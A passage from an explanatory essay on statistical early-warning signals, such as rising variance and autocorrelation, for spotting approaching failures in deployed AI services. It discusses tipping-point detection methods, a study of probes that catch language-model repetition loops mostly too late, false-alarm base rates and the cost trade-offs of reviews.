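dx = −x dt + ky dt + σ dW₂

Here k is the effect of document faults on complaints. Both parts have a recovery rate of 1 per week. With σ² = 1,

variance of complaints = 1/2 + k²/4

If the bank lets the assistant rely more on these documents, so that k rises from 0 to 4, the variance grows from 0.5 to 4.5 and the weekly AC1 from 0.37 to 0.69. These equations have no tipping point at any value of k, but an analyst who used only the complaint rate would conclude that recovery had become much slower and a tipping point might be near.

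The signals here do reflect a real increase in the service's sensitivity to shocks. With k = 4, a document fault of one unit eventually raises complaints by about 1.5 units. Kéfi and colleagues likewise regard slowing down as a general sign of growing sensitivity. Troude and colleagues report evidence of such one-sided interactions in brain recordings from epileptic seizures, which researchers have often explained as a tipping point. They also argue that systems with several parts pass through this stage before a real tipping point, which would make the danger look closer than it is.

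Even when a large change follows a warning, it may be an improvement. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students' maths practice, about 78% of those with early signals later had a major change in their scores. But the signals could not distinguish students who were about to fail from those about to make a breakthrough.

### Testing for the predicted curve

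One response to these criticisms is to demand more than an upward trend. Near a tipping point, variance should not only rise but accelerate in a particular way. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, presents a method called TIPMOC that fits the curve

variance = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

where u is the slowly changing condition and u_c its value at the tipping point. The other numbers come from the fit, although theory predicts that γ is ½ for the ordinary kind of tipping point. TIPMOC also fits a straight line. It raises an alarm only if the curve fits much better at three successive steps, after a penalty for its extra parameters.

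In simulations of several systems with tipping points, the method detected 93–100% of the tipping points in advance. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems without a tipping point. In the first, only the random noise grew stronger, but variance rose so steadily that Kendall's τ averaged 0.87, higher than for any of the systems that did tip. The second was the smooth overgrazing model with K = 2.

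The first result is less impressive than it looks, because variance in that system rose in a straight line, which is the alternative TIPMOC allows for. If shocks to an AI service grew at an accelerating rate, for instance because its user base doubled every few months, TIPMOC might give a false warning of a tipping point. Its estimates of the tipping point's location were also unreliable. Depending on the system, between 21% and 91% of them fell within a tolerance of 10% of the distance covered.

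Masuda has not applied TIPMOC to real data and notes that there is little experimental evidence that variance accelerates in this way. The simulations used up to 50 values of the condition, with 100 readings at each. A bank would need almost a century to collect 5,000 readings if it took them weekly, or seven months if it took them hourly.

TIPMOC checks only for rising variance, so it would give no warning if a basin narrowed, sensitivity shrank or reports went missing. An equivalent for falling variance would be harder to build, since these mechanisms don't all produce the same curve.

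### Alarms that come too late on language models

The closest test on language models is *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (November 2026), which studied answers that fall into a repetitive loop and continue until the length limit. It sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three fairly small open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It then marked the token (a word or part of a word) at which each loop began.

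Their detectors, called probes, read a model's internal activity as it writes. The researchers set each alarm threshold so that about 5% of healthy answers would trigger it. The table converts the published rates for the simplest probes into approximate numbers of answers in the main test.

| Model | Loops | Loops detected | Alarm before the loop began | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 116 | 76 | 200 |
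| Llama | 284 | 284 | 169 | 180 |
| Mistral | 315 | 312 | 82 | 170 |

The probe detected 99% of Mistral's loops but gave early warning of only about a quarter of them. The two rates can differ this much because an alarm counts as a detection even if it comes after the loop has begun. A typical Mistral loop began after about 400 tokens and ran for another 3,700, so the probe had plenty of time to detect it. Modified probes with extra training gave early warning of at most 39% of the loops.

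A rule that flagged every answer reaching the length limit also scored almost perfectly on a standard measure of classification. But it could not give advance warning, because its alarm came at the last token. Operators evaluating a monitor should therefore record when each alarm came as well as whether it was right.

Because a model becomes more certain of its next word once it is stuck in a loop, the study also tested an alarm for low uncertainty. This test is directly relevant to falling variability. The alarm detected 97% of Mistral's loops, but only 7.5% of those alarms came before the loop, compared with 17% for alarms at random moments. Uncertainty fell because the failure had already happened, which resembles the calm after flickering more than a warning before a collapse.

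The probes learned from examples of loops and did not measure recovery, so the study is not evidence for or against critical slowing down in language models. It also covers only one kind of failure within single answers, so it is weak evidence about complaint rates over months. The probes did not always transfer well to prompts from new sources, where the simplest probe gave early warning for only 20% of the loops it detected on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

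### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly good signal produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 AI deployments are heading for failure, and that a signal flags 60% of those 10 and 20% of the other 190. It raises 6 correct alarms and 38 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are correct.

The signal is still informative, because a flagged deployment is nearly three times as likely to fail as an average one. A deployment without a flag has a 2.6% chance of failure, about half the average. For half of the flags to be correct, the signal would have to flag only about 3% of healthy deployments.

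*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) recommends a measure of skill called informedness, which does not depend on how common failures are. It is the share of failures caught plus the share of healthy cases cleared, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect signal scores 1. The signal in this example scores 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4. EWSNet scored only 0.12 on the monthly lake data at its most sensitive setting.

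Whether 38 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Suppose an expert review costs €10,000 and always prevents an impending failure. The table shows the net savings from reviewing only the flagged deployments or all 200, compared with reviewing none.

| Cost of one failure | Review the 44 flagged | Review all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | −€140,000 | −€1,500,000 |
| €200,000 | €760,000 | €0 |
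| €1,000,000 | €5,560,000 | €8,000,000 |

The signal is worth using if a failure costs between about 7 and 39 times as much as a review. Below that range, the false alarms cost more than the signal saves. Above it, the four missed failures outweigh the cost of reviewing everyone, so the company shouldn't wait for a warning. Du Plessis and colleagues similarly argue that people shouldn't wait for a warning before taking a precaution that costs nothing.

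A company with many deployments can spend less on false alarms by running a cheaper second test before a full review. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag about 11 of the 44 deployments, and about a third of those flags would be correct. It would also miss two or three of the six real failures. Variance and AC1 from the same chart are not independent tests, but an audit or a controlled shock comes closer.

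The table also omits the risk that managers will learn to ignore the signal after dozens of false alarms, in which case it would prevent nothing. But a missed failure may be impossible to undo. Carpenter acknowledges in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that intense monitoring isn't practical for every threatened ecosystem, but warns that collapses are costly and hard to reverse. A bank could reasonably accept many false alarms for an assistant that makes irreversible payments, but very few for one that only explains fees.

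### Can any result prove the theory wrong?

If variance can either rise or fall before a collapse, every chart seems to fit the theory. Even a flat chart is no reassurance, since *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* concludes that a transition may be near when no signal is detectable. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that nobody can test a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time.

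Each mechanism predicts a combination of results. For example, if the strength of the shocks stays constant, a rise in AC1 from 0.37 to 0.78 requires variance to quadruple. But an analyst can explain almost any pair of variance and AC1 values by assuming that the shocks changed too, so data from one chart can't refute the linear model.

A third measurement, the time a small, controlled deviation takes to halve, can test the linear model. In the earlier case of a complaint rate with a variance of 0.4 and a weekly AC1 of 0.78, the model implies that this takes 19 days. If the bank causes such a deviation and it halves in five days, the model is wrong for that service, whether or not the shocks changed.

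The bank's shock test could also have refuted the idea of a narrowing basin. Twelve reviewers took 4.4 hours to halve a surge of 300 drafts. If four reviewers with better tools had been twice as fast, they would have needed 2.2 hours. If they had done that and cleared larger surges just as well, the bank could have dropped the hypothesis and treated its lower variance as an improvement.

Testing predictions about failure itself requires more than one service. In the most dangerous of the narrow valleys described earlier, the average time to escape was nine months. A service there would have about a 26% chance of surviving a year, so one year without failure is only weak evidence of safety. If five independent services were all in that valley, the chance that none failed within a year would be about 1 in 800. If all five were instead in the original valley, where the average escape time was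 18 years, that chance would be about 76%.

This answers the objection for specific mechanisms but not for the general statement that falling variance can hide fragility. No single result could refute that statement, because it is only a claim about what is possible. It can justify an inspection but not a forecast of collapse. Mechanisms can also act together and cancel each other's effects, and several entries in the table of signatures are "varies", so an analyst could choose a convenient explanation afterwards.

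An operator can close much of that gap by recording a prediction before the test. The bank might write that it suspects a narrowing basin, expects the four reviewers to fail to clear 300 extra drafts within a day, and will run the test before the next model update. If the reviewers do clear the drafts in a day, the bank has to give up that explanation rather than switch to another that fits the same chart. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a deployed AI service.
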